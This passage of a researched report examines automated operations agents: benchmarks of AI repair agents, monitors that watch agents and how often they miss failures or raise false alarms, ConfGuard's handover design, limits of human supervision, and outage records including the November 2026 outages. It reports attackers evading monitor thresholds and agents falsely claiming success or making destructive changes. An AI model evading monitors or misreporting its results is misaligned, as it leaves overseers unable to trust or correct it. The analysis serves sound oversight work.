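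The results support Tane on routine faults. Claude Code repaired about 76% of SREGym's faults and averaged about 12 minutes per run, close to the ten minutes that Treynor and colleagues allow for diagnosis and mitigation. The results give less support to his promise that engineers will receive good evidence when a problem is new. The agents misdiagnosed new kinds of failure most often, and an engineer who received their reports on the faulty disk would have started looking in the wrong place. SREGym gives agents no way to page a person, so it can't show whether they would have recognised their limits.

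Hochstein's forecast fits the results on undo, in which the agent seldom succeeded when it retried from the state left by a failed repair. But engineers might find the damaged service easier to fix than the agent did, especially with a complete log of the agent's commands. The experiments also used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when he wrote.

Both predictions can come true at the same company. Suppose it has 100 incidents a year, and engineers would resolve them in an average of one hour each, for a total of 100 hours of disruption. If an agent repairs 76 of them in 12 minutes each, those incidents cause about 15 hours of disruption. The other 24 can then take up to about three and a half hours each before the company is worse off than without the agent. But those 24 are presumably harder. If engineers would have needed two and a half hours for each, the agent's failed repairs can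 add only about an hour per incident before they cancel out the time saved. A single failure that adds 25 hours would also cancel out the year's gain, so an operator needs to know how bad the worst failures are as well as how often the agent succeeds.

The two writers disagree less about how to begin. Tane advises teams to pick their noisiest alarm, let an agent read the telemetry but not change anything, and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Hochstein's scenario can't happen at this stage because the agent can't make anything worse. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar use of the company's own model. The model reads alerts about failures in testing and releasing software, and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. Wrongly deciding to wait can still prolong an outage, since nobody gets up to fix it.

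Their disagreement matters most when the agent gets permission to act. Tane would have it make some repairs automatically and submit others to an engineer for approval. As in Amazon's retail outage, approval adds little if the engineer relies on the agent for the facts. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, recommends that operators give an agent more authority only after tests at that level of authority show that the service recovers and the side effects are acceptable. By that rule, an agent that had passed its tests for restarting programs would still need separate tests before it could change a database.

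Researchers could test Hochstein's forecast by giving one group of engineers a newly broken service and another group the same service after an agent has tried and failed to repair it. The difference in recovery time would show how much harder the agent had made the problem.

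## Experiments on monitors and human supervisors

A program or a person has to notice an agent's mistake while the agent is still working to stop it before an engineer has to untangle a failed repair. Tests of monitors need to count both missed mistakes and false alarms, because either can lead to an outage.

### What automatic monitors watch

Some monitors look for unusual inputs. A standard one, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an input lies from the normal pattern. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested it on sensor readings from simulated jet engines. The detector flagged every reading that a fixed attack had altered, and only 1.9% of unaltered ones. But an attacker who knew the alarm threshold could stay under it on every reading tested.

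Other monitors look for changes in behaviour. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained one on healthy runs of AI agents. It predicts each step from the earlier ones, using the agent's text, the tools it calls and how long they take. The difference between prediction and reality is the "surprise", which the monitor adds up:

new total = previous total + surprise − allowance (but never below zero)

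The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 4. If an agent suddenly goes wrong and surprise jumps to 6, the alarm sounds at the first bad step. If the agent drifts slowly, with a surprise of 1.5 at each step, the total grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds at the ninth.

Many runs end too soon after a mistake for the monitor to catch it. Dubey tested the monitor on another team's collection of runs, setting it to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, and it caught under 5% of the failures. It caught about half of the failed runs that continued for at least nine steps after the mistake, but none of those that ended within three steps, which made up 61% of all failures.

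A third kind of monitor checks an agent's actions against rules. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes one that learns its rules from recorded runs. One such rule is that an agent is probably stuck if it keeps returning to the same states. People can also write the rules. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal rule monitors caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. The paper itself is about agents that act on out-of-date information. A rule against doing so would have stopped AWS's delayed enactor from applying its old plan, but it could also block an agent because some irrelevant detail had changed.

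Monitors can also watch the service rather than the agent. Cloudflare's automated test detected its 2025 outage within three minutes, while AWS's monitoring took 82 minutes to detect the load-balancer errors. Neither company says how often its alarms are false, so these incidents show how long detection took but not how accurate the monitors are.

### How well they do

Two other methods check what the agent claims. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned, and also had a second language model judge whether a run had gone wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that report success when they have failed.

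| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise monitor (Dubey) | 54% | 17% of healthy runs | During the run; under 1 millisecond a step |
| Recalculation (Dubey) | 60%, or 96% with a check for missing tool calls | 0 of 63 healthy runs | When the agent gives its answer |
| Language-model judge (Dubey) | 55% | 5% | After an extra model call |
| False-success detector (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | 72% | Half of its alarms | When the agent claims success; about 1 millisecond |
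| Learned rules, strictest setting (*Automata from Agent Traces*) | 11% | None | During the run |

The tests used different agents and failures, and their false alarm figures measure different things, so the table is not a ranking of the monitors. In 1,000 runs, the false-success detector would flag 100, 50 of them correctly, and miss about 19 other false successes. A language-model judge that flagged equally many runs caught only 13% of the false successes and took about four seconds per judgment.

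Recalculation does well because it checks the answer against something independent of the agent, but it only works for tasks whose answers can be calculated, which excludes deciding whether a server is safe to delete.

Combining monitors should help when they miss different things. Dubey's judge caught every agent that drifted from its goal but only 18% of those that had received corrupted information. The surprise monitor caught every agent that had received corrupted information. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a layered design that saves time on routine actions by having a language model judge only the actions that earlier checks leave undecided.

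A monitor that stops an agent can do more harm than the agent's mistakes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports a test in which an agent got 144 tasks right by itself and 41 right with a monitor that could withhold the agent's answers. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, 86 of which the agent had got right when working alone. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have stopped about 130 wrong answers instead of 100.

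Monitors can also fail when an operator changes the model. When Dubey trained the surprise monitor on one model's runs and used it on another's, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Retraining fixed most of the problem, but if an operator replaces a model without retraining the monitor, false alarms could repeatedly stop the service.

The response to an alarm also matters. Dubey rolled flagged runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. This rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% in a control that just tried again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. False alarms do less harm when they trigger a quick retry than when they stop the service, so a monitor that triggers retries can tolerate more of them.

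### How ConfGuard decides to hand over

Arunkumar and colleagues built ConfGuard, which supervises an AI agent that plans machine maintenance. A program reads an engine's sensors and estimates how many more operating cycles the engine can safely run. A language model then looks up the relevant procedure in the manuals and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker can mislead the agent by planting false text in the manuals or by altering the sensor readings.

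The sensor check relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never increases, and that each cycle of use reduces it by at most one cycle. The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles since it was made, and compares the new estimate with the median of the results. If the difference is too large, the monitor abstains. The agent then makes no decision, and the case goes to a human maintenance planner.

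Suppose earlier estimates imply that an engine has 80 cycles left, and the tolerance is 20. A new estimate of 70 passes. An estimate of 15 goes to the planner, and so does one of 105, because an engine's remaining life doesn't increase on its own. The monitor leaves rejected estimates out of the history, so one outlier can't distort later comparisons.

To set the tolerance, the researchers ran the monitor on complete records from untampered engines. They widened the tolerance until the average share of readings on which the monitor abstained met a target of 5%, with a small margin. They proved that the expected share for another untampered engine is then also at most 5%. The proof requires at least 19 such records, from engines like those the monitor will check in service. In the main test, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of clean readings. However, the bound applies only to the average, and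 for one engine in ten the monitor abstained on about 7.6% of readings or more.

A second check compares the agent's order with what a fixed rule would recommend. If they differ, the agent gets one more try before the case goes to a person. The language model broke the rule on 41% of clean queries, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule called for something more definite. Without the retry, the system handed 46% of clean decisions to a person. With the retry, it handed over 8%. All of these handovers came from the sensor check, because the queries came from the later and noisier part of each engine's life.

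ConfGuard limits some attacks well. An attacker who knew its thresholds and could alter one reading could trigger needless maintenance on 4.6% of healthy readings, compared with about 50% for the Mahalanobis detector. But an attacker who lowered the estimate gradually triggered needless maintenance on 64% of healthy readings, because each accepted estimate joined the history and made the next decrease look normal.

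### Forcing the fallback

An attacker who only wants to stop the agent can alter the readings so that every estimate looks impossible. In Arunkumar and colleagues' test, this forced the monitor to abstain on 96.1% of queries when it kept a history of 30 estimates, and on 98.8% when it kept five. The 5% bound doesn't help because it covers only clean data. The monitor worked as designed and let no wrong order through, but the agent had almost stopped working.

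The researchers reply that such an attack is "loud", because an abstention rate far above normal across the fleet would alert the operator. This is reasonable for a fleet-wide attack but less convincing for an attack on a few engines, since some healthy engines already have abstention rates well above average. A faulty sensor update could also raise abstention rates, so the operator would still have to find the cause.

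Knowing about an attack doesn't clear the planners' queue either. Arunkumar and colleagues allow 30 minutes of a planner's time for each case. If an operator makes 100 maintenance decisions a day, the 8% rate produces eight cases, which one planner can handle in four hours. Under attack there would be 96 cases, which would take 48 hours, or six people working full days. A single planner would clear 16 cases a day, so the backlog would grow by 80 a day and reach 400 after five days. A report about an engine that really was failing could then wait 25 working days. Waymo's remote staff faced the same kind of surge during the San Francisco blackout, though no attacker caused it.

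The planners could probably cope if the operator could still return to fixed service intervals. The operator could then suspend the agent, maintain engines by the calendar and look for the interference without reviewing every case. Arunkumar and colleagues say that any real deployment needs a limit on escalations and a plan for when the monitor is saturated, but they tested neither. Once planners reach such a limit, the remaining cases have to fail open or fail closed.

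### The ironies of automation

Handing difficult cases to people depends on their being ready, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation itself makes this less likely. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then spends most shifts watching and gets little practice. When the machine fails, the operator has to handle an unusual situation that takes more skill than normal running, after their skills have faded.

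People also struggle to watch a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on such a display for no more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. In 2003, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room noticed that the alarm had failed. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without paying attention to them.

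Companies often install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can. Nobody can then check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge says operators can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall, and may not know what counts as acceptable. She also points out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

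Her paper uses earlier studies to support an argument about industrial plants and cockpits, and later experiments support part of that argument. Psychologists call a person's current understanding of what a system is doing "situation awareness". In one navigation experiment, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after an automated adviser failed, most likely because they had received information passively instead of working with it.

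This suggests leaving people some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, an engineer who supervises an AI agent might fix every tenth routine fault without it. That would slow some repairs but might shorten the worst outages.

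### Seconds to take over

Research on automated driving gives the best measurements of how quickly people can step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from when the car asked the driver to take over, or a hazard appeared, to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

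Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, so practice helps. They also took longer when they had more time available. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

These averages make people look more dependable than they are, partly because they leave out drivers who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and that a fast reaction can also be dangerous if the driver brakes or swerves too hard. They decline to recommend a safe warning time, but they discuss earlier reviews that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate.

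The studies measure how long participants took to make a first action in a task they already knew. A driver doesn't need to know why the software missed a stopped lorry ahead, but an engineer who takes over from an agent may have to work out what it has changed before touching anything. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, even when everything was working. At NATS and Cloudflare, specialists needed hours to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

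### Too many alarms

Alarms meant to shorten this time can lengthen it. Bainbridge warns, without measuring the effect, that a "proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". She thinks operators of large plants need alarms to find the right place quickly, and preferably some automatic analysis of those alarms too.

Suppose one broken pump upsets the rest of a plant and triggers 200 alarms in five minutes. An operator who needs 15 seconds to read each alarm will take 50 minutes to read them all, and the one for the pump could be anywhere in the list. If the system groups alarms by likely cause and shows ten groups, the operator can read them in two and a half minutes. But grouping requires a program to infer the cause, and an error could send the operator to the wrong part of the plant.

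False alarms add to supervisors' workload. If a monitor fires on 29.3% of harmless agent runs, a team that supervises 500 runs a day could get nearly 150 false alarms daily. People would probably start to dismiss them without looking.

### People who supervise AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge an agent's actions while it works, because reviewing only the final output misses errors and some actions can't be undone. This is a good reason to intervene early, but Bainbridge argues that people cannot check a fast computer in real time. The two arguments conflict unless the agent slows down or pauses before the actions that matter most.

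Even without time pressure, people can check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised AI agents whose code contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

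An operator therefore can't rely on an engineer's confidence, or on a record that the engineer ran some tests. It would be more useful to ask what result would show that the change is wrong, and then look for it. In the payroll example, an engineer learns little by checking that the server has been idle for three weeks, but would find the problem by asking which jobs ran on it in the past year.

Supervision can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research by Shao and colleagues in which agents performed better when they worked with a person, although communication problems added steps when the researchers simulated the user. The evidence both for and against supervision is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research either uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures or is purely conceptual. Participants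 who know they are supposed to look for mistakes may well do better than engineers who have already approved dozens of changes that day.

### How fast a system can people supervise?

The answer depends on whether the person only has to stop the system or also has to understand it. The limits in the table are approximate because they combine results from driving, industrial plants and software.

| Time before serious harm | What a person can do |
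|---|---|
| Under about 3 seconds | Very little; the response has to be automatic |
| About 10 seconds | One familiar action, such as braking, if the person is present and gets a clear warning |
| Several minutes | Stop the system or start a fallback that the person has practised |
| Half an hour or more | Begin to diagnose an unfamiliar failure |

Suppose again that a company can tolerate 20 bad changes to its servers. If an alarm sounds after ten seconds and someone at the controls presses stop three seconds later, the agent can make about 90 changes a minute. If detection takes two minutes and an on-call engineer needs another five to respond, the limit is about three a minute. If the engineer also spends half an hour working out what is wrong before stopping the agent, the limit falls to about one change every two minutes.

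The engineer should therefore be able to stop the agent before investigating, without having to justify the stop in advance. Above these speeds, or when a single action can end the service, a program has to impose the limit. This is straightforward if stopping is safe and causes little disruption. For systems that can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight, Bainbridge suggests practising emergency responses until they are automatic, which gives operators time to think. She concludes that nobody should build a system if a failure can develop within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

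## Outage records and surveys of deployed systems

How often automated systems interrupt real services helps determine how much an operator should spend on restraining them. Experiments can't measure this rate because researchers choose which faults occur. Calculating it requires the number of outages that automated decisions caused and the total number of decisions the systems made. AI service providers publish a lot about their outages, but they seldom record whether a person or a program chose the action that started each one.

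### Status pages up to 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI reported on their public status pages up to the end of August 2024. The data include more than 500 incident reports from eight services, over periods of 11 to 43 months. The median incident took about an hour to resolve. Over 90% ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted more than a day.

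The availability figures depend heavily on how one treats partial outages, which affect only some users. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, and Chu and colleagues apply the same discount to every provider:

downtime = minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage

By this measure, ChatGPT was available 99.66% of the time and Claude 99.84%, so ChatGPT had about twice as much downtime. If partial outages count in full, the figures fall to about 99.4% and 99.5%, and ChatGPT's downtime is only about a quarter greater. Discounting partial outages raises Claude's figure more because nearly all of its outages were partial. The discount understates the downtime for a customer who can't log in during a partial outage.

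Availability calculated from the incident reports is lower still. On average, ChatGPT had an incident every 4.01 days, and each took 3.64 hours to resolve. If every incident had stopped the whole service, ChatGPT would have been available only about 96% of the time. But many incidents were much less severe, and the records link 157 incidents to ChatGPT but only 70 outages.

Whether Claude or ChatGPT fails more often depends on whether one compares the median or the mean time between incidents. Chu and colleagues conclude that Claude fails more often, because its median gap was 1.74 days, compared with 2.04 for ChatGPT. But Claude's mean gap was longer, at 4.79 days compared with 4.01.

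### Incidents inside Microsoft

Internal records contain more about causes. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. They drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative-AI services, compared these with incidents in other cloud services, and classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. The counts are confidential under company policy, so the study shows how causes compare but not how often the services failed.

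| Measure | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for AI services missed more failures and raised more false alarms than those for other services. The researchers attribute this partly to immaturity, since almost 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Users were also often the first to notice gray failures in which a model returned nonsense without an error message.

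Infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. A bad setting counts as a configuration problem whether an engineer or a program chose it. The study's closest measure of harmful automated decisions is the 3.8% of severe incidents whose symptom was a malfunctioning content filter. Some of those filters blocked valid requests and others let harmful material through, so wrongful blocking made up at most 3.8% of severe incidents. But a filter that turns away a few legitimate users a day would probably never cause a severe incident.

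In a second Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Monitors detected about 74% of the incidents automatically. This is higher than the 62% implied by the earlier study, but the two studies cover different services and levels of severity. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model).

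When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues classified it by the one that appeared first in its summary. Suppose a machine fails and an automatic program then sends its traffic to servers that can't handle it. If the machine failure appears first in the summary, the incident counts as an infrastructure failure, even if the program's decision caused most of the damage.

### Availability in 2026

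Providers' status pages show availability over the previous 90 days. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82% for claude.ai, or about 25 hours of downtime. By 26 August, the figure was 99.36%. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's status pages for 4 September.

| Service | 10 June | 26 August | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% | 99.4% |
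| Anthropic's API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 99.5% |
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% | 99.44% |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 99.64% |
| OpenAI's APIs | – | – | 99.94% |

The June and August figures cover periods that overlap by only about two weeks, so Claude's improvement over the summer was probably real. The August and September figures cover almost the same period. A 99.9% uptime target allows 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days, and only OpenAI's APIs met it among the services in the table. ChatGPT's figure is close to its average for 2023 and 2024, while Claude's is lower, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

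OpenAI also reported 100% uptime for its coding agent, Codex, although it had logged an incident of almost two hours on 3 September, within the same 90 days, that caused "elevated errors" in four parts of Codex. OpenAI cautions that its figures are aggregates across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers may see something different. The start times are also uncertain, because Notebookcheck reported that complaints on Downdetector, which collects users' outage reports, spiked that day before the official entries appeared.

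### Losing a model through its provider

A product that sends every request to one model is unavailable whenever that model is. If the product's own software is available 99.9% of the time and the API it uses is available 99.46% of the time, the product as a whole is available about 99.36% of the time, which means about 14 hours of downtime in 90 days.

If providers fail independently, adding a second one should remove nearly all of the model's share of that downtime. At September's rates, ChatGPT and claude.ai would both be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days. But on 3 September alone, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes, and xAI's Grok had trouble the same day. Some requests presumably still succeeded, so customers of both companies didn't lose the full 78 minutes, but the overlap is a reason not to assume independence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic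 named a cause. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data-centre region that all three companies supposedly use, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers' outages and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. In their data, ChatGPT had no outage on 22 of the 29 days when Claude had one, so it would have been a useful backup. But it did have an outage on the other 7 days, whereas its overall rate would predict about three. The difference could be due to chance or to both services failing more on weekdays.

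A provider can also withdraw a model on purpose. It may suspend the model after a security problem, restrict it to certain customers or retire it in favour of a newer one. The customer's product then stops even though the provider's machines are running normally. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic did this on a small scale with a feature that lets Claude join video calls. It investigated for about an hour and a quarter why Claude couldn't join new calls, then paused all automatic joining while it worked on the fault. Calls in progress continued, but adding Claude by hand didn't work reliably either. Chen, Yan and colleagues describe a restriction on a single customer, whose requests were overloading a Microsoft service. Engineers temporarily limited that customer's request rate, which protected availability for everyone else.

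A model's retirement is harder to plan for than a fault because nobody will restore the model. Suppose a company needs three weeks to adapt its product to another model. It loses no service if it gets two months' notice, but with one day's notice it is down for 20 days, as much downtime as a 99.9% availability target allows in 55 years. A usable fallback is therefore a second model that the company has already tested, along with monitors trained on that model. Notebookcheck recommends running a smaller model on the customer's own hardware. The smaller model would give worse answers but would keep working when a provider is unreachable.

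### The outages of November 2026

The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) recounts a series of outages at large American organisations within days of each other in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email failed first. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide. JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down on Monday, and on Tuesday Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal network had trouble. Many people suspected AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

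The organisations gave more ordinary explanations. The first four in the table come from Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), and the NSA's comes from IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*.

| Organisation | Cause it gave at the time |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A months-old bug, more traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
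| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
| United Airlines | A technology problem |
| NSA | Degraded service during scheduled routine maintenance |

#### Was it a coincidence?

One company founder told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Whether the number of outages was unusual depends on what counts as an outage. An analyst told Walker that Downdetector normally records about five major outages in 30 days and had recorded three in the latest 30. If outages occur independently at the usual rate, about 11% of weeks would have three or more, so even all three falling in one week would not have been unusual. Six in a week, the number that alarmed some experts, would happen by chance about once in 15 years at that rate. But those six include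 an outage of the NSA's internal network, whose failures the public seldom hears about, so Downdetector's usual rate doesn't apply to them.

Downdetector still received nearly 6 million problem reports from the US that week, the highest weekly total in a year. The total depends on how many people use the failed services and how many of them report problems, so a failure at one big bank can raise it as much as failures at several smaller banks.

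#### The patching explanation

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested a different kind of shared cause. He argued that AI tools now find security flaws much faster than before, and that organisations are straining their systems by rushing to install patches, the fixes for those flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for his office went further and said botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. It also cites a newspaper report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

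The explanation is plausible even if every patch is installed carefully. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. An organisation that installs one patch a week would have such an outage about every 19 years, while one that installs 300 a week would have one about every three weeks. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, so patching did increase in at least one bank.

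The evidence for the particular outages is much weaker. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and his written statement named no affected system and gave no technical findings. The NSA's public account mentions neither AI nor urgent patches. The accounts don't contradict each other, because a patch installed during scheduled maintenance can introduce the kind of bug that Chase described. But nobody has published the details needed to check the explanation, such as which patch it was, whether an AI tool had found the flaw, and whether removing the patch restored the service. Warner was also promoting a bill on AI safety at the time, and several of the executives who endorsed the explanation sell security software.

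If Warner's office is right, AI contributed to the outages by finding the flaws, but people decided how fast to fix them and how much to test. The case would resemble Amazon's retail outage, in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Warner told WVTF in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026) that he did not believe AI agents had run amok, and that nothing so far tied the FAA's failure to AI.

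#### What happened at the FAA

The FAA's failure has the fullest public explanation because Congress held hearings on it. Scribner (2026) explains in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that the failed network carries the radio and radar information controllers need. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was replacing old copper connections with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

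FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a preliminary account on 1 December, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had failed to install a new router on 21 October. He came back on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself. He eventually forced the installation through, and the router flooded the rest of the network over the backup copper line, which was meant to keep the site connected.

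The network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it made old equipment unstable. The trouble began at about 3:30 PM Eastern time and reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The work in Arkansas also seemed to set off a similar device that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier. L3Harris stabilised the network by cutting off both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 PM. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop.

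The FAA then disabled broadcasting on about 60 similar routers. A limit on how many connection attempts each site could send would have contained the flood without anyone having to find its source, if the older equipment could enforce it.

The parties still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre, and has asked the manufacturer to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, replied that the device worked as configured and wasn't a router, according to the Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, called the outage "our vendor's error" and asked his department's inspector general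 to investigate. He also conceded that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better. Everyone involved has a stake in the answer, including Duffy, who was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

L3Harris's record with other equipment also provides little evidence about a fault that depends on this combination. The company told the Los Angeles Times (*FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026) that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. But FedScoop reports that only 69 of the upgraded routers were in operation, out of more than 3,600 planned.

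None of these accounts lists AI as a contributing cause. The router was still an automated system that kept acting on a bad configuration faster than people could respond. Whether this outage is included in a count therefore depends on whether the count covers every automated decision or only AI incidents.

### What the records leave out

Providers choose what to disclose, and in Chu and colleagues' data only 33 incident reports (6.15%) came with a postmortem, the provider's later explanation of the cause. If providers had blamed an automated decision in none of the 33, such decisions could still have caused almost 9% of all the incidents, at the 95% confidence level. That limit holds only if providers pick incidents to explain at random, but they are more likely to explain the ones that reached the news.

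The forms engineers fill in after an incident create another gap. Neither Microsoft study has a category for outages caused by an agent's decision. If an agent deletes a live system, one engineer might record a configuration issue because the agent had too many permissions, and another might record an operation error because somebody started the agent. Amazon's explanation of the Cost Explorer outage, "misconfigured access controls", would fit the configuration category. A count of such records could show no agent-caused outages at a company that had several. A count could also be too high, because after a well-publicised case staff may blame an agent for any fault that appears while it is running.

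Surveys of organisations can uncover incidents that never become public, but their results depend on the wording of the question. If the question is "Has an AI agent caused an incident in the past year?", respondents must decide whether a deleted database or a wrong answer in a test counts, and they may not know whether either happened. The share who say yes also depends on how many agents each organisation runs. If each agent has a 1% chance of causing an outage in a year, about 10% of organisations with ten agents would say yes, and 95% of those with 300, although the agents are equally reliable. A sponsor that sells tools for controlling agents would benefit from the larger figure. Surveys would be more useful if respondents reported the number of outages, their length and the number of actions the agents took, along with the same figures for changes made by people.

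The records also omit most of the outages that automation prevents. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that 19.7% of the severe incidents ended because the service recovered by itself, for example through retries with growing delays, but those incidents had already become serious enough to be reported. The researchers acknowledge that Microsoft's automatic tools fix some problems before customers notice, and such problems may never enter the data. An operator could estimate how many outages its automation prevents by logging every automatic restart and failover, then replaying a sample of the faults on a test system with the automation switched off.

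## Legal requirements and operating practice

Operators can restrain an automated system without waiting for better outage records, and in some industries the law requires them to. The most specific requirements apply to securities trading, where one faulty program can make more than a thousand trades a second.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 small orders into millions. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, which left it with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and about $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It lost over $460 million. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital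 Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 engineers wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed the code on seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth, flagged orders activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because the counter no longer stopped it when the orders were filled.

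From 8:01 AM, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but it hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

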